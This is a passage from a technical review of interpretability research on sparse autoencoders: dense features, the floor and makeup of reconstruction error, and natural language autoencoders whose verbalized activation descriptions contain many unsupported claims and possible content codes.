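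Each pair encodes one line, with one feature for each direction along it, because a feature's activity can't be negative. Suppose some quantity t in the activations is spread evenly between −2 and 2. A single feature can represent t only with an activity of t + 2, which averages 2. Two opposed features can each represent the distance from zero in one direction, and their total activity averages 1, which halves the sparsity penalty.

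In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves that two features are enough for data that vary along one line, even if some of the values form a distant cluster. When the penalty is small, a quantity that stays at its minimum on more than half of tokens gets one feature, and any other quantity gets an opposed pair. The best zero point for a pair is the median, so neither feature is active on more than half of tokens. The proof covers the original penalty. Sun and colleagues found their pairs in newer kinds of SAE, but the same restriction on negative activity applies there.

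Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, removed the usual restriction to non-negative activations by building an SAE that keeps the largest activations whether they are positive or negative. One of its features is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in two sentences that differ only in that word. The usual SAE design splits such an axis into two features, even where the model itself represents a single axis. An explainer that describes the two features separately gets passages from only one end of the axis each time.

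### Six kinds of dense feature

Sun and colleagues sorted dense features from the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B into six kinds, with an automatic test for each.

| Kind | Test | Cutoff | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the text | Rank correlation between the activation's strength along the feature's direction and the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start | Above 0.4, positive or negative | Activity |
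| Current topic | Share of changed verdicts that went the intended way when the researchers steered the model | Above 0.75 | Effect on output |
| Output uncertainty | Share of the encoder direction that lies in the ten directions with the least influence on next-token scores | Above 0.2 | Weights |
| Initial letters | Share of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens that start with the same character | At least 90% | Weights |
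| Parts of speech | AUROC for predicting activity from whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Above 0.75 | Activity |
| Main direction of variance | Cosine similarity with the direction along which activations vary most | Above 0.75 | Weights |

The position test used 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Features that track position in a sentence or paragraph are most common before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text appear throughout the model. The paragraph features did not respond to line breaks that the researchers had added purely as formatting, so they seem to track real paragraphs. A model can use this information, for example, to predict when a sentence will end. It needs the information on every token, which would explain why the features are dense.

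The features that control uncertainty are a clearer example of features described by their function. Their activating passages are hard to interpret, and they mostly promote tokens that rarely appeared in training, so neither the passages nor the tokens would help an explainer much. Sun and colleagues instead looked at how the model rescales its activations before making a prediction.

For example, an activation might be (3, 4), where the first number raises one token's score relative to the rest and the second has no direct effect on any token's score. The model divides the activation by its length, 5, so the first number becomes 0.6. If the second number were 0, the length would be 3 and the first number would become 1. The second number therefore reduces the first number's effect on the scores and makes the prediction less certain.

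Features 14325 and 13748 in layer 25 seem to work like this. Their combined activity closely follows the uncertainty of the model's predictions, and removing their line from the activations made the predictions more certain. The effect was much smaller when the researchers held the rescaling fixed, as expected if the features act through that rescaling. One sentence can describe what these two features do, but it describes the model's internal arithmetic rather than anything in the text.

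Other features in this category had hardly any effect on uncertainty. In layer 25, three-quarters of the features that pass the uncertainty test are dense, and these make up 40 percent of the layer's dense features. Sun and colleagues don't claim to know what all of them do.

The initial-letter test identified 114 features in layer 25, of which 21 were dense. Some are narrower than the one for R, such as a feature for tokens that start with "Br", which is active on only 0.6 percent of tokens. These features differ from the "starts with S" feature in the work on absorption because that feature concerned the first letter of the current token.

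The parts-of-speech test used 10,000 sentences with grammatical labels. Single categories such as verbs poorly predicted when a feature was active, but a combined category of "meaningful words" (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) gave an AUROC of about 0.8 for many dense features in early layers. In layer 2, one feature of a pair is active on words that carry much of the meaning, and its partner is active on names and on words such as "the" and "in".

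An earlier workshop paper by Stolfo and colleagues, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (2025), reported that dense features align with the main directions of variance. In the fuller study, this was true of one opposed pair, which lies close to the direction of greatest variance. The pair has no obvious meaning, so its label describes its direction but not its function.

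The classification is less about function than it first appears, because the tests for position and parts of speech only show what accompanies a feature's activity. They don't show whether the model uses the feature to track position or part of speech. Sun and colleagues chose the cutoffs for illustration, and they used an order of priority to classify the few features that passed two tests.

### The pair 7541 and 2009

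Features 7541 and 2009 form an opposed pair in layer 12. In one text, 7541 is active on facts about a casino and 2009 on the search for a buyer. In another, 7541 is active on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference. Such features stay active over long runs of tokens and often switch when the topic changes.

Sun and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to describe feature 7541 from five passages at a time. The descriptions were often specific when all five passages came from the same text, such as "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series", but were vague when the passages came from different texts, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

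One explanation is that the pair works rather like the words "former" and "latter", which refer to different things in different texts. Feature 7541 would then have no fixed topic, and would mark whichever topic the current text had assigned to it. Sun and colleagues tested whether such features influence what the model writes:

1. Give Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of a text, and collect the phrases in it that activate each feature for five or more tokens in a row.
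2. Have the model continue the text normally.
3. Have it continue twice more, each time removing the pair's line from the activation of the last token and adding one of the two features at twice its earlier strength in that text.
4. Ask Gemini whether each continuation is more like the first feature's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.

They then counted how many of the verdicts that steering changed had moved in the intended direction. If steering had only added noise, the expected share would be about half. For several pairs in the middle layers, the share was above three-quarters, and 7541 and 2009 were among the highest.

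Gemini labeled 4.3 percent of the cases for this pair unclear when it compared the continuations with phrases from the same text, and 71.1 percent when the phrases came from other texts. Across the 11 pairs for which Sun and colleagues give figures, these rates ranged from 2 to 5 percent with phrases from the same text and from 53 to 80 percent with phrases from other texts.

The steering results are good evidence that the pair affects which topic the model continues with. The rise in unclear verdicts is weaker evidence that the features have no fixed meaning. Phrases about healthcare won't help anyone judge a continuation about a casino if 7541 marks a different topic in each text, but they also won't help if it stands for a general property that Gemini can't recognise. Sun and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out general features that remain uninterpretable.

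The pair could also reflect an ordinary general property, the difference between background subjects and events. Casino facts and healthcare could both be background subjects, while the search for a buyer and the press conference are both events. Two texts are far too few to establish this. A better test would be to write texts in which the same topics swap these roles and see whether the features swap topics too.

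### The dense features without an explanation

Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense features. The exact share depends on what counts as an explanation, because the pair on the main direction of variance and some of the uncertainty features have a category but no known function. The classification also covers only one model, with one dictionary per layer.

Brian Chen and Josh Batson give some independent support in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). They inspected the ten densest features in a dictionary of 30 million and had plausible interpretations for six, many of them concerning punctuation and grammar. One is active where a sentence is unlikely to end. Only the densest feature clearly resembled any that Sun and colleagues had found. Chen and Batson found no opposed pairs, but they saw no reason why their type of dictionary should form them. It was a transcoder,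 which predicts the output of parts of the model's computation instead of rebuilding an activation.

Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the unexplained features combine several sparse features, which could happen when an SAE allows too few active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data from 50 known features, with 11 active at a time on average, and trained an SAE that could use only five at a time. The SAE distorted the most frequent features most. Training favoured mixtures because their squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct features under the same limit.

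A dictionary can also have far too many dense features. In the most extreme case in Zhang and Wang's study, which they call pathological, 10 percent of the features in a JumpReLU dictionary for a Pythia model were active on more than 90 percent of tokens. So many dense features are more likely to come from a failed dictionary than from the model's own computation.

Even if researchers explained every dense feature, most undescribed features would remain. The figures for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B imply that a little over 100 of about 16,000 dictionary features are dense, which is less than 1 percent. The DECODE experts, in contrast, called over 40 percent of the features in a dictionary of that size noisy. Nearly all of those noisy features probably activate too rarely to be dense, and nobody has tested whether descriptions by function would work as well for them.

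## What the dictionary leaves out

Even a feature that nobody can describe has an entry in the dictionary, with a direction and a set of texts that activate it. The reconstruction error has neither, so an explainer has no passages to read and nothing to label. Researchers often call it dark matter. For an activation x with reconstruction x̂, the definitions are:

```
e = x − x̂                                  (reconstruction error)
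fraction unexplained = average of ‖e‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²
```

Here x̄ is the average activation, and the second line equals 1 minus the fraction of variance explained. The error is separate from the problem of bad descriptions, because a dictionary could have a perfect description for every feature and still leave a third of the variance unexplained.

An SAE's reported error can also be misleadingly low. Many models produce a few very large activation values on certain tokens, often the first token of a text. These massive activations can put most of the variance along a single direction, which an SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. If that direction carries 90 percent of the variance and the SAE misses 30 percent of the rest, the reported error is only 3 percent.

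In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the main direction. In the other models they tested, the SAEs missed at least 12 percent of it. These were small dictionaries trained on only 5 million tokens, so better ones would presumably miss less. But the problem also affects published dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the main direction is about 2.1 times the reported figure.

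### A floor that size doesn't remove

Larger dictionaries rebuild activations more accurately, so one might expect the error to shrink towards zero. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that it seems to shrink towards something else. For TopK dictionaries of n features trained on GPT-4, with k features active per token, the formula that fitted best was:

```
error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n)
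        + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)
```

The error here is the unexplained fraction. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on n. With 128 active features, the formula gives an error of 0.34 for a dictionary of 131,000 features, 0.23 for one of 16.8 million, and 0.18 for an infinitely large one. Allowing more active features lowers this minimum error slowly, from 0.20 with 32 to 0.18 with 128.

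Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor and could only guess at the cause. They suggested that activations might contain some unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary reconstructs very poorly. To check this, they tried SAEs on purely random data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, gives exponents which imply that doubling the dictionary size cuts the error, excluding any floor, by about 3 percent on random data and 16 percent on GPT-2 activations. Error from noise would therefore fall slowly enough that it could look like a floor, but this doesn't show that noise is the cause.

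The floor is also an extrapolation to an infinitely large dictionary. The formula describes only one family of SAEs, so a different method might get below the floor.

### How much the missing part matters

The error substantially worsens the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature dictionary, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 percent as much computing power. The same dictionary scores far better on a more common measure, recovering 98.2 percent of performance. That measure uses activations set to zero as its baseline, which damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

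Later work measured the error's role in the model's computation. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, an Anthropic team in 2025 traced paths of influence from input to output in an 18-layer model, using a single dictionary of 10 million features that spanned the layers. About 39 percent of the influence, weighted by strength, passed through reconstruction errors at some point. With separate dictionaries for each layer and the same total size, the share was 63 percent. The lower share with the single dictionary may be partly due to its shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 and so had fewer points where an error could enter.

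A direction can also have high variance but little or no influence on the model's output. The survey describes a study by Braun and colleagues in which the direction with the highest variance at one site had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 features to represent that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. An unexplained 20 percent of variance could therefore account for much more or much less than 20 percent of the model's behaviour.

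### Predicting the error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error vectors of published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They computed the errors on about 247,000 tokens of general text, then fitted a linear map (a matrix plus an offset) to predict the error e from the activation x. They used 150,000 tokens for fitting and the rest for testing.

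The earlier example shows why this could work. Its dictionary had only the direction (1, 0), which left the error (0, 1) for the activation (3, 1). The error is always the activation with its first number set to 0, so a linear map can predict it perfectly. A linear map can therefore predict the error left by a missing direction. If the SAE instead chose the wrong features on some tokens, the errors usually wouldn't follow such a simple rule.

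The map predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error vector, depending on the dictionary. Engels and colleagues summarize this as about half. The squared length of the error was easier to predict: a linear function of the activation predicted 70 to 95 percent of its variation, which they summarize as over 90 percent.

The map does more than add missing length. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10 percent too short, and if the map only corrected for that, its predictions would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The similarity was about 0.5. The activation also predicted the length of the error better than the token's identity, the number of active features or the model's loss did, except in the first few layers, where the token's identity did better.

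Larger dictionaries also did poorly on largely the same tokens as smaller ones, although their extra features reduced the error. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error on that token well.

### What stays constant

Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that the map predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". If 25 percent of the variance is unexplained and the map predicts half of the error, about 12.5 percent of the variance is nonlinear error. If a larger dictionary cuts the unexplained variance to 20 percent but leaves the nonlinear part at 12.5 percent, the linear part falls from 12.5 to 7.5 percent, and the map predicts only 37.5 percent of the error.

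In the middle layers studied, with the number of active features held fixed, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew from thousands of features to a million. All the improvement came from a drop in the linear error. In some other layers the nonlinear error also shrank a little, and it fell when more features could be active.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the survey reports a fitted curve for the total error of 0.186 + 2.708 × n^−0.317, where n is the number of features in the dictionary. The curve gives 31 percent unexplained with 16,000 features and 22 percent with a million, and it levels off just under 19 percent. That floor is above the level of the nonlinear error, so if both trends continued, even an enormous dictionary would leave some error that a linear map could predict.

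The "half" in these results is approximate for another reason. Engels and colleagues averaged the map's accuracy over the individual numbers in the error vector, giving each equal weight regardless of its variance. Suppose an error vector has two numbers with variances of 9 and 1, and the map predicts 90 percent of the first variance and 10 percent of the second. The average is 50 percent, but the map predicts 82 percent of the total variance.

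### How the two parts differ

If linear and nonlinear error were the same kind of error, the split between them would only reflect the limits of linear maps. Engels and colleagues looked for differences between the two in several ways.

One test again predicted squared length, this time for the linear and nonlinear error separately. If an activation is a sum of sparse features at right angles, a linear function can predict its squared length. For example, suppose an activation contains direction a at strength 3, direction b at strength 4, both or neither. Its squared length is then 9, 16, 25 or 0, which is exactly its dot product with the fixed vector 3a + 4b. Across 329 dictionaries, the squared length of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict than that of the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

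They also trained one new SAE on the linear part of the error and another on the nonlinear part. To get the error, they chose a dictionary of 16,000 features, for which the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE for the linear part left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left 59 percent. Llama 3.1 70B then described 1,000 random features from each SAE, and the descriptions for the linear part scored about 5 percentage points higher.

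These gaps are small. An SAE could still reconstruct 41 percent of the nonlinear error, and the SAE's features were only slightly harder to describe. The nonlinear error therefore isn't pure noise, and it doesn't seem to consist of concepts that defy description.

Finally, they added each part back to the reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions improved. Both parts helped roughly in proportion to their size, though the linear part perhaps helped a little more.

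Engels and colleagues suggest that the error is a sum of three things:

```
error = features not yet learned + dense signals + mistakes the SAE introduces
```

They hypothesized that the first two make up most of the linear part and that the SAE's mistakes make up most of the nonlinear part. To test this, they fed an SAE its own reconstructions, whose true features they knew. They hid some dictionary entries and added noise either to the input, to imitate a dense signal, or to the output, to imitate mistakes. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on artificial data made from random directions, even with no noise added, so it depends on real activations being structured much like the reconstructions.

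If the hypothesis is right, much of the nonlinear error comes from the SAE rather than the model. Suppose an SAE wrongly adds the direction for Korean text, at strength 2, when reconstructing an English word. The error then contains that direction at strength −2, although the model represented nothing Korean. Adding the error back cancels the mistake and improves the predictions, so the last test can't show that the model uses nonlinear error as information.

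### Candidates for what is missing

Research since 2024 has partly clarified what the dictionary leaves out. The possible contents of the error differ in whether anyone could describe them in words and in which part of the error they would probably appear.

| Possible content | Likely part of the error | Can words describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts too rare for the dictionary | Linear | Usually |
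| Dense signals | Mostly linear | By function, if they have one, but noise has no description |
| Curved features | Mostly nonlinear | Yes, if several entries are taken together |
| The SAE's own mistakes | Mostly nonlinear | No, because the model represents nothing there |

#### Rare concepts

SAEs tend to learn frequent features first, so a concept that rarely comes up may have no feature in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but their dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60 percent of them. They thought capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens might take a dictionary of a billion features.

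Another approach, which takes less compute, is to train the dictionary on text where the concept is common. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with 9,200 tokens of physics papers, searched a general web collection for similar text, and used the 13.9 million tokens they found to retrain a dictionary for Gemma 2B. They then looked at the ten tokens each feature promotes most. The specialised dictionary covered far more of the rare tokens in physics papers, including many physics terms, than one retrained on the whole collection.

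Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, tested the error more directly. They left a general dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B unchanged and trained a second, small SAE to predict its error on one kind of text. The second SAE had 1,024 features, of which about five were active on each token. Adding its output to the original reconstruction gave these results:

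| Text | Fraction of variance explained before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Chemistry | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| United Nations debates | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The new features for chemistry were also easy to describe, for example as "Oxygen in chemical contexts" or "Supramolecular structure formation". They had an average detection score of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the original dictionary's features. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers tested the new features on chemistry texts and the old ones on general web text. But it is the clearest evidence that part of the error consists of ordinary concepts that the dictionary lacked.

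The experiment gives less evidence about the floor, the share of variance that remains unexplained. The largest gains were on languages that were rare in the original dictionary's training data. On general web text, the original dictionary explained 72 percent of the variance, and adding the chemistry, Russian or United Nations features left that figure almost unchanged. Retraining the entire dictionary on a single subject raised the figure for text on that subject to between 83 and 85 percent, which still left at least 15 percent unexplained, and lowered the figure for general text to between 45 and 52 percent.

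In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 on medical questions and answers alone. These dictionaries explained 15 to 20 percent more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries and contained features for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. O'Neill and colleagues also repeated the 2024 error tests and found that a linear map predicted less of the remaining error. This fits the idea that much of the linearly predictable error comes from concepts a dictionary has not learned.

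They describe the remainder as smaller and more purely nonlinear. However, they report a higher value for nonlinear error, which they define as a share of the activation's variance, not of the error. By that definition, the specialised dictionaries left more nonlinear error than the general ones, and the total fell only because the linear part shrank by more than the nonlinear part grew. Either way, specialising doesn't seem to remove the nonlinear part.

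The missing structure can also be mundane. Dorrell derived conditions that an optimal dictionary's errors must satisfy and checked whether SAEs trained on web text met them. The clearest violations involved whitespace in computer code. Spaces and line breaks carry meaning in code that they mostly lack in web pages, so the SAEs had not learned to represent that meaning.

#### Dense signals

An SAE would need about 1,000 active features to reconstruct a signal spread evenly over 1,000 directions on every token. An SAE limited to 60 active features can capture only part of that signal, however large its dictionary. This would explain why the floor falls when more features are active, and why some linear error might remain in even the largest dictionaries. A dense signal could be noise, or it could have a function that researchers can describe, as with the dense features that regulate the model's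 uncertainty.

Engels and colleagues suggested giving SAEs a separate channel for dense signals, free of the sparsity limit. Delisle and Tan tested a simple version of this in 2026. They removed the main direction of variance from the activations, trained the SAE on what was left, and then added the direction back. With the same number of active features, the error outside that direction fell by 33.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B, which would bring it from 33 to about 22 percent. In the other models, it fell by only 0.8 to 4.9 percent. One dense direction was therefore a major cause of error in Qwen, but most of the error in the other models has other causes.

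#### Circles and other curved features

Some concepts seem to have a shape in a model's activations, whereas SAEs are designed on the assumption that each concept has its own direction. In several language models, the activations for the days of the week lie around a circle, with Sunday between Saturday and Monday. A position on this circle takes two coordinates, so no single direction can represent the day.

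Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Four entries, pointing up, down, left and right, can rebuild every point exactly with at most two active at a time, and their total activity averages 1.27. A dictionary could instead use 24 evenly spaced entries, with only the nearest one active. This misses about 0.6 percent of the squared length but lowers the total activity to just under 1. A large enough sparsity penalty therefore favours the 24 local entries over the four, despite their reconstruction error.

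In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle. The SAEs kept lowering their loss by covering the circle with more and narrower entries, until they had dozens. Michaud and colleagues worried that common features shaped like curves or curved surfaces (manifolds) could use up entries that would otherwise go to rare concepts. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million distinct features.

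Whether this happens in language models depends on how quickly features become rarer down the list and how quickly extra entries stop helping with a curved feature. Neither rate is known. Crowding occurs when the extra entries keep helping for long enough to be worth more than an entry for a rare concept. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary as well as the angle, the SAEs stopped adding entries early, but the researchers leave open which case is realistic.

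A dictionary also leaves an error when it has too few entries for a curved feature. If the feature is a circle with seven evenly spaced entries, one active at a time, the average squared error is about 6.5 percent of the activation's squared length. The error changes direction as the activation passes from one side of an entry to the other, so the best linear map from the activation predicts only about 6.5 percent of it. Nonlinear error can therefore come from a familiar concept. But this doesn't explain error that remains however large the dictionary gets, because adding entries can make the error from a curved feature arbitrarily small.

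Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved shapes in Llama 3.1 8B for days, colours, ages and temperatures. Moving an activation gradually along a shape, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly, so the shapes affect what the model writes. The SAEs they tested captured these shapes only in fragments, using many overlapping entries. To represent years, most dictionaries had some entries that respond to the last digit and others that respond to the decade.

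An explainer given one such entry at a time may find an odd set of years and miss the concept. The group is easy to describe because its entries together represent the year. To find such groups, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which entries are often active together and which rarely are. This separated the groups for colours, days and temperatures, which comparing the entries' directions had failed to do.

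It is less certain that models compute with these circles. The survey reports that in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, transplanting only the circular part of an activation had most of the effect of transplanting the whole activation at that layer. But GPT-2 small also has a clean circle for weekdays, and it answered only 8 of 49 questions about weekdays correctly. Another possible explanation for the circles is that a model squeezes several related one-dimensional features into a small space, in which case the underlying features would be ordinary directions.

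#### Mistakes by the encoder

An SAE with the right directions can still select a poor combination of them, because its encoder picks all the active features in a single step. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that adds features one at a time for each activation, and kept the dictionary and the number of active features the same. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear error hardly changed.

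Bad choices by the encoder are therefore probably not the main source of nonlinear error, although gradient pursuit doesn't always find the best set of features either. If the SAE introduces most of this error, the more likely causes are directions that don't match the model's own, such as merged or absorbed features, and too strict a limit on active features. Engels and colleagues could also predict 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error from the reconstructions of earlier parts of the model, which suggests that some of the error contains information that other dictionaries had already captured.

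## How much of an activation can be put into words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in words without using a dictionary of features. One language model turns the activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and another tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. The accuracy of the reconstruction measures how much of the activation is preserved after conversion to text and back. The method comes from Anthropic, where Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied it to three Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

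### From activation to text and back

Both parts of an NLA, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, start as copies of the target model, whose activations the researchers want to understand. The verbalizer gets a prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of a token. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned linear map turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

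```
z = V(h)                                     (verbalizer: activation to text)
ĥ = R(z)                                     (reconstructor: text to activation)
L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²                      (training loss)
```

The researchers report accuracy as the fraction of variance explained, the same measure used for SAEs. They first scale every activation to length 1, so the text doesn't have to convey the activation's original length.

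Unmodified copies of the target model can't turn activations into text and back. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a later layer as input. The researchers therefore cut passages off at random points, record the activation at the last token of each, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. They train the verbalizer to write Claude's answer when given the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation when given the answer. Claude is given only the passage, so its answers are guesses about the activation. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

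The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation, the reconstructor uses each one to estimate the activation, and reinforcement learning makes the descriptions with the smallest errors more likely. The reconstructor also keeps learning from the new descriptions. The loss doesn't require readable English, so the researchers add a penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to its starting style. In early runs without Claude's summaries, some verbalizers began writing garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

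By the end of training, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. Fewer than 500 tokens of text can therefore capture most of the variation in an activation's direction. Reported figures for SAEs are often in the same range, but they come from other models and layers, so they don't show which method captures more.

### Whether the text contains a hidden code

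Two models trained together could develop a private code, such as an odd word order that gives the reconstructor information a human reader wouldn't notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the descriptions before the reconstructor received them. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its paragraphs or translating it into French lowered the variance explained only slightly, and this drop didn't grow during training. Cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but that also removes information.

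These tests are good evidence against a code in the wording but weaker evidence against one in the content. If the verbalizer wrote "James" whenever a passage mentioned any man, the reconstructor could learn to treat the name as "some man", and a French translation of the false claim would work just as well.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found codes like this in small models trained on template stories, where the true content of every activation is known. They appeared in all five runs of standard training. The reconstruction depended on 53 to 89 percent of the claims in the affected parts of the text, though many were false. With a separately trained reconstructor, that share fell to between 8 and 23 percent, while true claims kept their effect. It isn't known how common such codes are in full-sized models.

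### False claims

The descriptions contain many false statements about the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary passages and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims and judge them against the text. The text supported about 64 percent of the claims about its theme, 28 percent of those about named entities, and 24 percent of those about details such as quotations.

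For one passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's output had the right theme but included a chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that didn't appear in the text. Most false claims are also related to the passage but wrong about the specifics.

When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage, claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This is probably because the theme of a passage stays the same from one token to the next, while an invented detail has to be invented again each time. If the verbalizer picked one of ten kings at random at each token, two neighbouring descriptions would contain the same wrong king only 9 percent of the time. But the verbalizer may tend to repeat the same wrong guess, so a recurring claim can still be false.

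The rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs' descriptions stayed roughly flat during training. One might have expected it to fall, because deleting a true claim from a description hurts the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved.

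Another test measured how much a reader could learn from the descriptions. A language model that saw only the description had to pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates. It was nearly always right, even though the passages did not support most of the claims in the descriptions.

| Model | Training | Claims without support | Correct continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anthropic's released NLA | 92.6% | 98.0% |
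| Qwen2.5-7B | Repeat of the same method | 83.7% | 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Anthropic's released NLA | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Repeat of the same method | 77.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 96.2% |

Flow-NLA is Lek and colleagues' own variant. Its reconstructor gets a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has to remove the noise. The lower rates suggest that some of the false claims come from the way researchers train NLAs and aren't an unavoidable cost of putting activations into words. Even so, well over half of Flow-NLA's claims lack support. (The measure is strict, because a claim counts as unsupported unless the passage states or implies it. A reasonable guess about what comes next could fail.)

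### Starting from false descriptions

Since the first descriptions are Claude's guesses, the finished NLA might just repeat Claude's ideas. In a replication on Qwen2.5-7B in the summer of 2026, researchers changed the guesses, first by ending each one with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies takes up space and gives the reconstructor no information.

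Then they asked Claude for false statements related to the passage. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. It still correctly identified the passage's last word, "wheat".

| | Started on normal guesses | Started on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained from Claude's text, before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
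| Variance explained by the finished NLA | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims in the finished NLA | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the passage. The NLA that started on false statements eventually reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal NLA, although 99.3 percent of its claims were still implausible. But 92.4 percent of the normal NLA's claims were implausible too. Because both systems were wrong nearly all the time, the experiment doesn't show that a mostly truthful NLA and a mostly false one would score equally well.

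The researchers offer two explanations. One is that a few true statements account for most of the result. Claude usually quoted the last token correctly even when told to write falsehoods, and that token strongly influences the activation. In a side experiment, an NLA that started with only the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last token, reached 0.67 with less training.

The other possibility is that the false claims are informative because they vary with the passage. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese villages for texts about crafts and Japanese potters for texts about food, the reconstructor can learn what each invention stands for. This would be a content code of the kind Dingeto found.

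Other experiments on how much the specifics matter seem to conflict. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from Anthropic's released Qwen NLA. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2 percent of them, though this is a lower limit because the test is insensitive. Dingeto concludes that the reconstruction score depends mainly on the gist. But when another researcher replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in a description with others of the same kind, the variance explained by Anthropic's released NLAs fell by 0.39, compared with 0.10 for rewriting the topic and style.

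Both results can be right if the details convey overlapping information. A description that mentions a Korean king, a Korean court and a Korean chronicle loses little when one of them changes, but replacing all three changes which country the text is about. The details would then matter mainly because together they convey the gist, even if none of them is true.

The replication used one small, rather old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's training. The Opus 4.6 NLA makes far more accurate claims, so the 99.3 percent shouldn't be applied to it. But that NLA explains only 0.61 of the variance, less than either Qwen system, so a higher reconstruction score doesn't go with more truthful text across models.

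### Good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

An activation can be rebuilt from a description even if the description is wrong about what the activation does. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the text only has to pick out which activation it was.

A description might state that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news, or replacing it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the score.

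False claims matter most when they are about what the model is thinking, because there is no passage to check them against. The experiments that counted false claims only checked claims about the input text. Nobody knows whether an NLA is more or less accurate about a model's plans and beliefs than about the input text.

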